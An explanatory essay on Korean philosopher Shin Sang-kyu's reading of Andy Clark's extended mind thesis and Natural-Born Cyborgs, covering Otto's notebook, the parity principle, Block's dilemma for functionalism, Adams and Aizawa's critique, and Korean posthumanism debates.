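# Shin Sang-kyu on the extended mind and Andy Clark's Natural-Born Cyborgs

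## What do "extended mind" and "natural-born cyborg" mean?

Shin Sang-kyu (신상규), a philosopher at Ewha Womans University in Seoul, works on the philosophy of mind and of cognitive science. Several of Shin's papers examine the ideas of the philosopher Andy Clark, which Shin has also helped bring to Korean readers, in part through the Korean translation of Clark's book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003).

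The extended mind is the thesis that things outside the body, such as a notebook, can be parts of a person's mind. Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in a paper, noting in a footnote that their names appear in order of how strongly they believed it, with Clark first. Clark later called human beings "natural-born cyborgs" because their brains are by nature ready to merge with tools, with or without implants.

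### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) first argue for extended cognition, the claim that tools and surroundings carry out part of some human thought processes. Their main example comes from Tetris, a computer game in which the player steers falling shapes into slots. In it, three people must judge whether a shape on a screen will fit a socket. The first rotates the shape in imagination. The second can do the same or press a button that rotates the image on the screen. The third, in a cyberpunk future, has a neural implant that performs the rotation as fast as the computer does.

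Players of the real game can rotate shapes with a button, and the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had worked out how much time this saves. Rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while rotating it in the head takes about 1,000. Kirsh and Maglio also had evidence that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, before they have decided where to put it. They called this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a thinking task easier. Filling a hole in a dam with cement is a merely pragmatic action, because its purpose is the physical change itself.

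Clark and Chalmers then argued that rotation by the implant seems as much a piece of thinking as rotation in imagination. Rotation by the button has the same computational structure as rotation by the implant, except that the work is split between person and machine. The only other difference is that the implant is inside the skull, and appealing to that difference assumes what is in dispute. From this they drew the general rule that a process outside the head counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head. This rule is now called the parity principle, and Gallagher (2018), in *The Extended Mind*, treats it as the basis of the first of three "waves" of work on the subject.

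This argument depends more on the comparison with the implant than on the timings. The timings explain why a player would use the button, but they don't show that the button is part of the player's thinking rather than a fast aid to it. A reader who doubts that the implant's work is part of its owner's thinking has no reason to accept the same claim about the button.

One worry is that people should be able to do real thinking anywhere, while buttons and calculators are not always available. Clark and Chalmers partly accepted this objection. They thought it supported a requirement that the tool be reliably coupled to the person, which an engineer meets by always carrying a slide rule on his belt. The brain also loses capacities temporarily, such as during sleep or when a person is drunk.

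So far the argument concerns processing, and a critic could accept it and still hold that beliefs are only in the head. The second half of the paper is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed the museum was there before she recalled the address, just as people hold most of their beliefs without thinking of them at the moment. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

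Clark and Chalmers rejected the obvious alternative, that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address. They replied that this adds a needless step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, just as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory would. They answered the remaining differences between Otto and Inga in a similar way. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto has to read his information with his eyes, but the robot in *The Terminator* also sees its memories displayed in its visual field, and they still seem to be memories.

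Not every notebook passes. Clark and Chalmers listed four features of Otto's case that make it a clear one:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook where its contents would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They were unsure of the last condition, past endorsement, because a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Without this condition, a page that Otto trusts but has never read might hold his beliefs, but with it, whether something counts as a belief depends partly on its history as well as on what it does now. They expected the Internet to fail several of the conditions for most users in 1998, though some files on a person's own computer might qualify.

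In a 2015 lecture, described in James Madison University's *Dr. Andy Clark*, Clark discussed a real person whose situation resembles that of the fictional Otto. Patrick Jones has severe memory impairments and cannot remember whom he talked to minutes earlier, so he uses a smartphone and online storage to recover whom he met and what they decided. His case does not settle whether the phone is part of his memory or a very good substitute for it, because both descriptions fit what he does.

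### What the argument assumes

Functionalism defines a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, the state's material makes no difference, so a Martian with a brain of silicon chips could hold the same belief as a human being.

The parity principle relies on functionalism. To apply the principle, one imagines the outside process happening inside the head and asks whether it would then count as cognitive. This test proves something only if a process stays mental when its location and material change, and functionalism justifies that assumption. Clark and Chalmers came close to stating this outright: "What makes some information count as a belief is the role it plays."

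Shin (2011), in *반두뇌중심주의와 기능주의의 딜레마* ("Anti-brain centrism and the dilemma of functionalism"), identifies this as the fundamental reason for counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind. Shin cites a later remark by Chalmers that a very weak functionalism is enough. Chalmers held that if a state plays the same causal role as a mental state, we should presume it is one unless a critic finds a relevant difference besides being inside or outside the head. Anyone who thinks belief requires living neural tissue will reject even this weak version, so the details of Otto's habits will hardly matter to them. Other critics say the argument mistakes a cause of thinking for a part of it.

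The thesis is easy to confuse with an older one, externalism about meaning. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O. When a person on Earth and a molecule-for-molecule duplicate on Twin Earth say "water is wet", they are talking about different substances. So what they mean depends on their surroundings as well as on their brains.

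Content externalism is a view about a thought's content, or what the thought is about, while the extended mind is a view about its vehicle, the physical thing that bears the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* treats the two views as logically independent and uses Donald Davidson's example of sunburn to show why. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, but it is still on the skin. Similarly, a belief about water could get its content from the rivers of Earth and still be located wholly in the brain.

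Clark and Chalmers drew the contrast in terms of action. Putnam's twins behave identically because the chemistry of their rivers doesn't affect what they are doing at the moment. But if Otto had a twin who was identical from the skin inward and had written down 51st Street by mistake, the twin would walk to 51st Street while Otto walked to 53rd. Clark and Chalmers called their view *active* externalism because the notebook affects what Otto does in the present.

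### Humans as natural-born cyborgs

The 1998 paper discusses whether a notebook could be part of a mind. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, Clark treated such arrangements as the normal human condition. He had already sketched the idea in *Natural Born Cyborgs?* (Clark, 2000), written for the website Edge, where he said that he had no chips, implants or pacemakers in his body but was still becoming a cyborg.

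The argument starts from a view Clark took from neural network researchers, that the brain is a device for completing patterns. Someone who hears the first bars of a song, for example, can supply the rest. Such a device is good at recognising faces but poor at long chains of logic. On this hypothesis, people can still plan holidays and run economies because they use outside symbols to break hard problems into steps that a pattern-completer can handle. Few people can multiply 667 by 999 in their heads, but with pen and paper they can multiply 9 by 7, write down the result, go on to 9 by 6, and continue one easy step at a time.

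In a 2003 review of *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, Neil Levy retells another of the book's examples, which involves chimpanzees. Chimpanzees can tell a pair of matching objects from a pair that differ, but only those that have learned to associate physical tokens with sameness and difference can judge whether two pairs show the same relation. The tokens reduce the harder problem to the easier one, because the animal only has to compare tokens. Clark suggested that words simplify problems for people in the same way.

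Clark called it an important and largely unresolved question why humans have gone so much further than chimpanzees, and he offered one possible explanation. Human brains may be unusually plastic, and a long childhood gives them time to develop around the language and tools available. On this account, learning builds new circuitry as well as storing facts, so a brain that develops with writing comes to differ from one that develops without it. Clark wrote that the proper working of such a brain has always involved drawing on props outside it.

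If that is right, the cyborg has a long history. Clark put speech and counting at its start, followed by written text and numerals, then printing, and most recently digital formats that carry text, sound and images. He called these stages "mindware upgrades". In the book's introduction, extracts of which appear in First Things' *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, he added that the merger that matters is in how information is processed, which requires no implants. He therefore thought talk of a coming "post-human" age mistaken, since the readiness to merge with tools is itself human. Clark thought it newer that some tools have begun to adapt to their users, which also blurs the line between user and tool.

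The debatable claim here is that tools give people abilities that were never innate in them. It goes further than the point Levy (2004) made in *Cyborgs-R-Us*, which nobody disputes, that every brain needs a suitable environment to develop, as a child must encounter a language in order to learn one. The multiplication and chimpanzee examples are decent evidence that tools add abilities, but a sceptic can accept this and still regard the pen and tokens as equipment. To show that the equipment is part of the mind, Clark needs the parity principle or a similar argument.

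### Tools that disappear in use, and their dangers

Clark thought that some technologies merge with their users better than others. On a visit to Los Alamos National Laboratory he saw stores of old computing equipment, too heavy and awkward for anyone to mistake for part of themselves. Shores (2012), in *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, summarises the distinction that Clark drew from it. An opaque technology keeps causing its user trouble and so stays at the centre of attention. A transparent one fits the user's body and projects so well that it becomes "almost invisible in use". Whether a technology is transparent has little to do with how well its user understands it. Hardly anyone knows how their hippocampus works, yet it never gets in the way, while a person can understand a computer thoroughly and still have to struggle with it when it crashes.

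Clark's examples of transparent tools include the practised writer's pen, the artist's sketch pad and the blind person's cane. The performance artist Stelarc has a mechanical third hand, which he controls through muscles in his abdomen and legs. After years of practice, he no longer thinks about those muscles and simply moves the hand. Tools usually take time to become transparent, and Simms (2017) quotes Clark's description of this as a drawn-out process of "co-evolution" between people and their tools. Transparency is a different test from the four conditions because it concerns a person's attention rather than what stored information does for them. A cane can therefore be transparent without storing any beliefs.

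The book admits that merging with technology has dangers, and its contents list in the USI Library catalogue includes a late chapter called "Bad Borgs?". Publishers Weekly's *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) says that Clark acknowledges harms such as social alienation and information overload, but gives them only "a passing nod". Levy was harsher. He took Clark to argue that people who are already cyborgs have nothing to fear from new devices, and called this a non sequitur. Levy seems right about the inference. Our long history of merging with technology is a reason to doubt that it is alien to human nature, but it doesn't show that any particular device is good for the people who use it. If anything, the extended mind makes the possible harms more serious. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person,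 which would make stealing Otto's notebook closer to injuring him.

Levy also objected to Clark's idea of knowledge. A stranger who is asked whether she knows the time may say "yes" before she looks at her watch. Clark took this answer literally, holding that she knows the time because she can retrieve it quickly and easily. He then imagined a device that projects reference books onto the retina, and held that its wearer could likewise claim to know the meaning of an unusual word while still looking it up. Levy accepted Clark's claim about the watch but not the one about the dictionary, because knowing what a word means is a skill, the ability to use the word properly, and a person can have either the skill or the definition without the other.

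Clark could give up the dictionary example and keep the thesis. He had written in the Edge essay that tools typically complement what the brain does rather than copy it, so he need not find every kind of knowledge in the tool. He could add that the wearer never endorsed the definition in the past, whereas Otto had endorsed the address in his notebook, but this reply rests on the one condition that he and Chalmers doubted. The concession would still limit the thesis, because the notebook would hold facts while the skills stayed with the living person. Levy made this point about the devices of his day, which could only look words up. Software can now use an unfamiliar word correctly in a new sentence, but that does not mean its user has learned the word. Clark and Chalmers wrote their four conditions for stored information, and the conditions give no rule for a borrowed skill.

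## How does Shin assess Clark's extended mind?

Shin defends the extended mind against its best-known critics but prefers a stricter theory of mind than the one Clark bases it on. Clark relies on functionalism, and Shin considers Clark's version very liberal, meaning that it sets few limits on what can have a mind or be part of one. The terms of this assessment come from a problem the philosopher Ned Block raised for functionalism in general.

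### Block's dilemma

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block argued that every version of functionalism is either "liberal", ascribing minds to things that have none, or "chauvinist", denying minds to things that have them. Functionalists had themselves made the charge of chauvinism against the view that pain is a state of the brain, since that view implies that creatures without brains can't feel pain.

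Block illustrates how little a functional definition specifies with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its first state, a dime produces a Coke, while a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine into its second state. In the second state, another nickel produces a Coke, and a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change. The definition specifies nothing else about the two states, so they could be positions of a gear or charges in a circuit. Nobody thinks the machine has desires, but the simplest kind of functionalism treats human desires as states of the same sort, defined by a much longer table of inputs and outputs.

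Block thought such definitions too easy to satisfy. Suppose pain is defined as the state that skin damage causes and that makes people say "ouch" and worry, which wrinkles the brow. A machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch" could meet this definition and feel nothing. A more detailed definition would only require a more elaborate machine. Block imagined a body that looks human from the outside but has a crowd of little men in its hollow head. Lights show them the signals from the sense organs, buttons control the muscles, and a card on a bulletin board shows the current state. Each man follows one rule, such as pressing a certain button and changing the card from G to M when a certain light goes on. Together they reproduce the functional organisation of a whole person, though it is hard to believe that the group has a mind of its own. Shin discusses another version,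 in which the people of China do the little men's work.

A functionalist can try to exclude these systems by tying the definitions more closely to scientific psychology and the details of the human body. But the more such detail the definitions include, the more creatures they exclude merely for being built differently from us, which is the chauvinism functionalists originally objected to.

### What a state is for

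Shin took up this dilemma in a 2010 paper, *'기능'과 기능주의* ("The concept of 'function' and functionalism"). According to its abstract, the most reasonable way to avoid both mistakes is a functionalism based on biological proper function. A thing's proper function is what it is for, given the history that explains why it exists.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only pumping is its function, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) points out. On the historical account of function, which comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, this is because earlier hearts' pumping, not their noise, explains why hearts exist today. Maraguat, in *Hegel’s Organisational Account of Biological Functions*, contrasts this account with Robert Cummins's idea of function, which concerns the work a part does within a system.

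The abstract states Shin's conclusion without the steps leading to it, but the idea's appeal is clear enough. If the people of China copied the pattern of a person's mental states, the arrangement would not have a mind, because evolution never shaped it for remembering or feeling pain. A Martian with a silicon brain could still have a mind, because evolution on Mars might have produced silicon organs for remembering, with the same function as ours.

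The account has drawbacks. Block mentions a newly created cell-for-cell duplicate of a person, which cannot remember the person's bar mitzvah because it never had one. If memory requires an organ with the right history, the duplicate cannot remember anything, not even what it saw a minute ago, although it behaves just as the original would. The word "biological" also matters, because artefacts have purposes too, and Millikan's concept covers them. If a designer's purpose were enough, someone could organise the people of China for the purpose of remembering, and the liberal result would return.

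### The mind as nothing but the brain

The 2011 paper on brain-centrism discusses Clark's view alongside related views. It criticises the assumption that mental processes are brain processes, or at least that only the brain can carry them out. Following the philosopher Mark Rowlands, Shin traces this assumption to Descartes, who held that the mind is non-physical and also, in effect, that it is somewhere in the head. Later philosophers attacked the first idea but not the second. Shin observes that even functionalists, whose theory doesn't require the mind to be made of any particular material, still assumed that mental processes take place in the brain. Shin therefore calls both functionalists and those who identify the mind with the brain "neo-Cartesians".

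Several lines of research reject this picture, and Korean writers were grouping them together as "embodied cognition". Shin worried that the name made rival theories look like parts of one theory. According to the mildest of them, thinking is *embedded*, meaning that it works properly only in the kind of environment it is designed for. A neo-Cartesian can accept this, because thinking that depends on the environment can still happen entirely in the brain. Shin describes embedded cognition as a last refuge for brain-centred theorists who admit that surroundings matter. To reject brain-centrism outright, a theorist has to claim that something in the body or the world is literally part of the thinking.

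### Coupled to a mind, or part of it?

The best-known critics of the extended mind, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, deny that Clark has justified this stronger claim. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* begins with a joke in which Clark explains that a pencil thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which means inferring that a thing is part of someone's thinking because it interacts closely with that person. They point out that nerve cells make muscles contract but are not part of the muscles. A person could also carry a rock everywhere and trust it completely without the rock becoming part of that person's memory.

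Adams and Aizawa think we need a "mark of the cognitive" to decide whether a process is cognitive, and they propose one with two parts. First, cognitive states must involve content that does not come from convention. A white flag means surrender because people have agreed that it does, and the words in Otto's notebook get their meaning in the same way. People cannot agree on what the firing of a set of neurons will mean. Second, the process must be of the right causal kind, which they identify by psychological laws such as those governing how people form and recall memories. They hold that, on present evidence, only processes in the brain meet both conditions.

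Clark challenged the first condition with diagrams in which overlapping circles represent overlapping sets. The overlap gets its meaning from convention, yet a person can picture the diagram and reason with it. Adams and Aizawa replied that the convention explains only how people came to have such images. The invention of the car likewise explains how people came to have mental images of cars, but no convention makes those images mean cars. Clark's example is therefore not decisive, but Adams and Aizawa still need to explain how brain states get their meaning. They point to several theories without settling on one.

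Clark challenged the second condition by suggesting that scientists might yet find a single framework covering both Otto's notebook and biological memory, just as the same kind of mathematical law describes the sizes of cities and the frequency of avalanches in sandpiles. Adams and Aizawa answered that a possibility is not evidence. They added that the brain can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive a car, while a DVD player cannot, because the brain processes information differently from consumer electronics. Software now does all of these things, so the distinction would have to rest on how brains do them rather than on what devices cannot do.

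In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark blames much of the dispute on "crossed wires" and rejects both the charge of fallacy and the argument from the proposed mark of the cognitive. Shin sides with Clark. In the abstract of a second 2011 paper, *인지의 징표와 심성의 확장* ("The Mark of Cognitive and the extension of mentality"), Shin grants that Adams and Aizawa make important points but holds that defenders of the extended mind can answer them adequately.

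In the paper on brain-centrism, Shin argues that Clark does not conclude that something is part of the mind just because it is coupled to the mind. Clark is offering a new interpretation of what the body and the world contribute, so a critic cannot simply assume the old one. Shin also thinks that Adams and Aizawa read the parity principle too strongly. They list differences between notebooks and brains, but Clark claimed only that both hold information ready to guide what a person thinks and does, which does not require them to work alike in every respect.

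I think this answers the charge of fallacy, because Clark counts the notebook on the basis of the job it does for Otto, and the rock does no such job. But it leaves open which jobs are cognitive. Walter (2010), in *Cognitive extension*, argues that the parity principle cannot be applied without an independent account of what makes a process cognitive, and that anyone who has such an account no longer needs the principle. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* makes the principle look weaker still by reversing it. On the reversed version, if something in the head would not count as mental out in the world, it is not mental in the head either. People do not ordinarily regard an address in a notebook as mental, so the address in Inga's memory would not be mental until she consciously recalled it. Few people would accept that conclusion, but the parity principle alone gives no reason to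 prefer Clark's direction of argument.

The debate continued in 2012, when the Korean journal *철학논집*, which had published Shin's papers on function and on the mark of the cognitive, published two more papers on the extended mind in one issue. In *How, and How Far, is the Mind to Be Extended?*, Ko In-seok (2012) judged much of the dispute to be verbal, a propaganda battle between two research programmes that could complement each other. Ko still had one objection to Clark and Chalmers, which was that an artefact needs something to interpret it before it can work as part of a cognitive system, while the brain does not. This comparison seems uneven to me because it compares part of one system with the whole of another. A memory trace in the brain also does nothing until other parts of the brain use it, and Otto and his notebook, taken together, need no outside reader. Ko added that a compromise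 will not work for every purpose, because questions about the status of artificially intelligent beings force a choice between the two programmes.

Like Shin, Lee Young-eui (2012) distinguished in *Issues of Extended Mind Theory* between depending on the environment and being partly made up of it. Lee also discussed the philosopher Ronald Giere's view that cognition can be spread over people and things but the mind cannot. On that view, a critic could accept Clark and Chalmers's conclusion about Tetris but reject their conclusion about Otto.

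Lee also asked whether functionalism implies the extended mind. As Miyazono sets it out in *Does functionalism entail extended mind?*, the argument from Otto needs the premise that Otto's notebook and Inga's memory have the same relevant functions. A functionalist could dispute that premise, and whether it is true depends on how finely we define "function".

### Shapiro and Clark on opposite horns

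Clark disagrees about how closely to define it with the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, whose theory of embodied cognition is the other main subject of the brain-centrism paper. Shapiro denies that a mind like ours could exist in any kind of body. Human depth perception, for example, uses the difference between the images in two eyes. It also uses head movements, because nearby objects shift more than distant ones when the head moves. If we had a different number of eyes, or if they were a different distance apart, the brain's procedure would have to change. Shin reads Shapiro as claiming that moving the head is part of seeing, not merely a help to it.

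Clark gives the body no such special place. He treats it as one component of a system that also includes the brain and the world, and he cares about the role each component plays, described quite abstractly. He likens philosophers who confine the mind to the brain and central nervous system to a neuroscientist who says real thinking happens in the cortex and so refuses to study the hippocampus.

Shin concludes that Shapiro and Clark have taken opposite horns of Block's dilemma. Shapiro ties the mind to the details of the human body and is willing to have his view called chauvinist. As evidence that Clark takes the other horn, Shin cites his reply to Adams and Aizawa that the notebook and the brain need not work alike. If they need not, they are equal only in a very loose and general sense. This looseness protects Clark from Adams and Aizawa's objection but leaves him open to Block's.

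Two anonymous referees doubted this verdict. One said that Clark and Shapiro are both functionalists who differ only in how abstractly they describe functions, so it was too strong to call their views incompatible. The other said that Shapiro rejects functionalism altogether. Shin replied that Shapiro at least rejects any functionalism that treats the mind as independent of the body, which is the kind Clark needs. Rowlands had tried to combine embodied and extended cognition in a theory of the "amalgamated mind", but Shin thought that combining them would require basic changes to both Clark's view and Shapiro's. The conflict seems sharper over vision than over Otto, because seeing depth as humans do may well require two eyes, but it is much less obvious that believing a museum is on 53rd Street requires any particular anatomy.

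Shin does not fully accept Shapiro's position either. Shin finds it reasonable as advice for a theory of human thinking, but far too centred on human beings as a test for minds in general. This criticism applies especially to an earlier paper, in which Shapiro required a mind to resemble ours in both function and physical structure and to have a suitable history of natural selection. Shin keeps the idea that a function limits the structures that can perform it, and proposes a "thick" notion of function, which includes some requirements on the physical basis of a mental state. Shin refers readers to the 2010 paper for the details.

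### Otto's notebook under three definitions

Shin does not apply this thick notion to Otto in the brain-centrism paper, so the following test is an illustration, not Shin's own argument.

If memory is whatever stores information and makes it available to guide action, Otto's notebook counts as memory, and so would a suitable arrangement of the people of China. If memory must behave as human memory does, the notebook does not count, because people tend to remember the first and last items on a list best, whereas a notebook keeps every line equally well. The silicon Martian would not count either if its recall differed from the human pattern.

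Proper function gives a less definite answer. Evolution shaped the brain's memory systems to keep what their owner has learned, but it did not shape notebooks, so on a strictly biological reading the notebook is not memory, however well it serves Otto. If the purposes of makers and users also count, the notebook has a stronger claim, because Otto writes his entries to guide what he does later. But a shopping list has the same purpose, and few people would call it part of the shopper's memory. A definition based on history would at least give Clark and Chalmers a reason to keep the condition they doubted, that Otto endorsed the entry in the past. A page that a stranger slipped into the notebook might guide Otto just as well, but it would not be there for the same reason as his own entries.

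Someone who holds Shin's 2010 position therefore probably could not endorse Clark in full. They could agree that minds can extend and that Adams and Aizawa have not shown otherwise, but they would need a further argument to show that Otto's notebook has the function of memory. Shin comes closest to addressing this in the reply to the referees, where Shin warns that a functionalism that goes too far in one direction runs into counterintuitive cases, and one that goes too far in the other stops being functionalism. Shin names Shapiro as a typical example of the second problem but does not say outright that Clark's view has the first.

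Clark has some defence here. Block's little men are most troubling when the state is pain, because it is hard to believe that they jointly feel any. Otto, by contrast, is not conscious of his belief about the museum until he looks it up, and he is a living person who is already conscious. So Clark could be liberal about where a person's beliefs are stored while being much stricter about what can have experiences.

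The wider claim of *Natural-Born Cyborgs* may fit the 2010 position better than the Otto example does. Clark's remark about the brain's proper working and its outside props is close to a claim about what the brain is for. If evolution did shape human brains to store and process information with the help of tools, a notebook might get part of its function from the brain that uses it. Adams and Aizawa could still answer that a tool is not part of the mind just because the brain was built to use tools.

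## How did Shin bring the natural-born cyborg to Korean readers?

Korean scholars were discussing the extended mind before Shin's papers of 2010 and 2011. In 2007 the psychologist Lee Jung-mo argued that psychology's concept of mind still rested on Descartes, whether psychologists took mind and body to be one substance or two. Shin later made much the same complaint about philosophers. Lee reviewed the philosophical work that extended the mind to the body and its surroundings, and added that human minds have evolved together with the artefacts people make. Lee concluded that psychology had to include artefacts in its account of the mind, and expected this to give applied psychology new subjects.

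Lee Jung-mo (2010), in *체화된 인지(Embodied Cognition) 접근과 학문간 융합* ("The embodied cognition approach and convergence across disciplines"), made the case for embodied cognition to philosophers. According to the abstract, the new approach could best explain how people and artefacts will interact in future societies, and could give the humanities, sciences and arts a common basis. Korean writers had not yet settled on a term for the extended mind. The paper's keywords include 연장된 마음, which borrows the Korean philosophical term for Descartes's extended matter, while the abstract uses 확장된 마음, which is closer to "expanded mind". The title of Shin's paper on the mark of the cognitive also uses 확장.

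Lee's abstract treats embodied cognition, extended cognition and the extended mind as more or less one approach, a habit Shin objected to a year later. This did little harm to Lee's project, since even the mildest of these theories gives artefacts some role in thinking. Conflating them matters more for the claim that humans are cyborgs, because if artefacts only support thinking that goes on in the brain, humans are just very good tool users and "cyborg" is a figure of speech.

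Shim Kwang-hyun (2010), in *유비쿼터스 시대의 예술과 인지과학의 공진화를 위한 시론* ("An essay on the coevolution of art and cognitive science in the ubiquitous age"), was gloomier about bringing the disciplines together. Shim, who taught film theory at the Korea National University of Arts, observed that Hollywood films such as *The Matrix* borrowed freely from cognitive science, but complained that in Korea conservative artists and scholars stifled the rare attempts to connect it with art early on.

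By 2014 the subject had a larger audience. The proceedings of the third World Humanities Forum, held in Daejeon that year, list one Korean talk on "posthuman distributed cognition" and another, by Wha-chul Son, on artificiality as human nature. Son's title is close to Clark's theme. The contents list does not include Shin.

### The Korean edition and Shin's own book

Shin translated *Natural-Born Cyborgs* into Korean as 내추럴-본 사이보그. Acanet probably published it in 2015. The title spells the English words in Korean letters instead of translating them, so a reader who doesn't know English couldn't tell from the title alone that these cyborgs are born that way.

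If the date of 2015 is right, the translation came twelve years after the original, when technology had caught up with some of Clark's examples. In *The Extended Mind*, a later summary of his view for the University of Edinburgh, Clark mentions the "humble but transformative smartphone" alongside wearable and implantable computers. The translation also came shortly before Korean interest in AI surged. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul, and Lee Da-un (2018), in *포스트휴먼 시대의 텔레비전드라마* ("Television drama in the posthuman age"), traces growing attention to AI in Korea to this "AlphaGo shock".

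Shin also wrote their own book, 호모 사피엔스의 미래 ("The Future of Homo Sapiens"), and later Korean scholarship on the posthuman refers readers to it. Its subtitle names both the posthuman and transhumanism, which are easy to confuse.

### Posthumanism and transhumanism

Transhumanism is a movement that promotes using technology to enhance human beings. Beranek, in *We Have Always Been Cyborgs by Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, adds that transhumanists look to genetic and cyborg technologies to help humanity survive and individuals flourish. Herbrechter (2025), in *Critical Posthumanism, Now*, defines posthumanism as a theoretical movement that explores a worldview in which human beings are no longer at the centre. Ranisch and Sorgner (2015), in *Post- and Transhumanism*, similarly write that posthumanism reconsiders what it means to be human, while transhumanism promotes enhancement. A posthumanist could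 therefore refuse every implant, and a transhumanist could want implants for quite traditional, human-centred reasons.

In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026), Herbrechter notes that "posthumanism" can mean a discourse about the posthuman, a being that somehow comes after the human. With the stress on "post-", the word can also suggest a departure from humanism as a way of thinking about people, without any new kind of creature.

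Some Korean writers use "posthuman" to mean a new kind of creature. Lee Da-un applies it to future people who will live a wholly new kind of life through science and technology, and to whom Heidegger's description of humans as beings directed towards death may no longer apply. Kim (2018), in *NBIC기술 융합과 포스트휴머니즘의 인간학적 지평* ("The convergence of NBIC technologies and the anthropological horizon of posthumanism"), treats transhumanism and the posthuman as stages. In Kim's account, the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC) has already begun to change human beings, which is transhumanism, and prostheses that replace the body now make it possible to evolve into the posthuman.

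Clark, who rejected talk of a post-human age, would dispute this picture. He sees the person with the implant as still an ordinary member of the species. Like many transhumanists, he is relaxed about new devices, and a posthumanist could welcome his claim in the Edinburgh summary that people are starting to see themselves as something other than "firmly bounded biological organisms".

Shin's criticisms of Clark are compatible with either posthumanism or transhumanism. The complaint that Shapiro's theory is too human-centred leans towards posthumanism, but it concerns which things can have minds, so someone could agree with it and still be for or against enhancing people. A subtitle that names both the posthuman and transhumanism doesn't show which side its author takes.

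### From old tools to enhancement

In Natural-Born Cyborgs, which Shin translated for Korean readers, Clark's argument that humans have always been hybrids starts from language. In a passage that First Things quotes, he writes that the biological "skinbag" has not confined the human mind since "the first meaningful words were uttered on some ancestral plain". If thinking has run partly through words, and later through writing and machines, then people have been hybrids for as long as they have talked, and being a hybrid is part of human nature. Nobody can then object to an implant merely because it joins a person to technology, since the same objection would count against teaching children to read.

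The conclusion removes one objection to enhancement but gives no reason to enhance anyone. It also depends on counting words and writing as parts of the mind, which Adams and Aizawa deny.

The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, who wrote *We Have Always Been Cyborgs*, has a version that avoids this dispute. In a John Cabot University interview, *Professor Stefan Lorenz Sorgner Publishes New Book On Transhumanism*, he calls language "our first upgrade", which children receive from the people who raise them. He says learning mathematics or history continues the process of "cyborgization". A person can believe this and still hold that all thinking happens in the brain. But "cyborg" then means little more than "educated person", and it is hard to see why already being one should settle anyone's doubts about a brain implant.

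The Korean blogger 요하네스 한 (Johannes Han) does not apply the word "cyborg" so widely. In *확장된 인간, 사이보그 그리고 인간-컴퓨터 심비오시스* ("The extended human, the cyborg and human-computer symbiosis"), Han grants that the cyborg is not entirely new, and considers people who wear glasses or ride bicycles as possible cases. Han also discusses Marshall McLuhan's idea that technologies extend the body and senses, but denies that everyone extended in this sense is a cyborg, because the technical coupling is different. Clark would reply that what matters is how closely tool and brain work together, and that a well-used pen can work more closely with the brain than a badly designed implant. That is a fair reply where thinking is concerned, but Han could still say that the kind of coupling matters for other reasons, such as whether the person can take the device off.

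### Do new technologies differ only in degree?

Even if Clark is right about the past, new technologies might differ from old ones in ways that matter. The case for continuity rests partly on the fact that older technologies prompted similar warnings. Levy begins his review of Clark's book with a myth from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which an Egyptian god offers a king the gift of writing. The king refuses it because he thinks people who rely on writing will let their memories weaken and mistake the appearance of knowledge for knowledge. Critics of search engines and smartphones say something very similar, yet hardly any of them would give up writing. This is a reason for caution about such warnings, though the king may have been right about memory, and readers may have found the loss worth it.

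The record of toolmaking goes back much further than writing. At the 2014 forum, Ellis Rubinstein of the New York Academy of Sciences pointed out that it is millions of years old, and that Neanderthals seem to have learned to control fire only about 400,000 years ago. In Rubinstein's view, technology had been changing people's experience of themselves since modern humans appeared, but the rate of that change was now "unprecedented".

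Clark also thought the process was speeding up, and wrote that the mind is "just less and less in the head". Speed is a difference in degree, but it could still weaken Clark's argument, which relies on a long childhood to fit the brain to its tools. If the tools change several times during one childhood, the brain may have less time to adapt, and the success of writing would be a poor guide to what happens next.

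Sorgner calls language an upgrade, but he still sees "a new dynamic" in genome editing and brain-computer interfaces because they greatly increase people's control. A brain-computer interface fits Clark's account easily because it resembles the neural implant in the Tetris example. Genome editing fits much less well. Each child has to learn to read afresh, whereas an edit to an embryo's genes takes effect before the child can learn or agree to anything, and the child's descendants may inherit it. Such an edit could also alter the brain's readiness to merge with tools, which Clark takes as given.

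Kim's case for a break with the past is weaker, at least in the paper's abstract. Kim points to prostheses that replace parts of the body. But Clark would happily use an artificial arm that does what a natural arm does as an example, and replacing more of the body does not obviously produce a new kind of being. Kim would need to show that the replacements do something that no earlier combination of person and tool could do.

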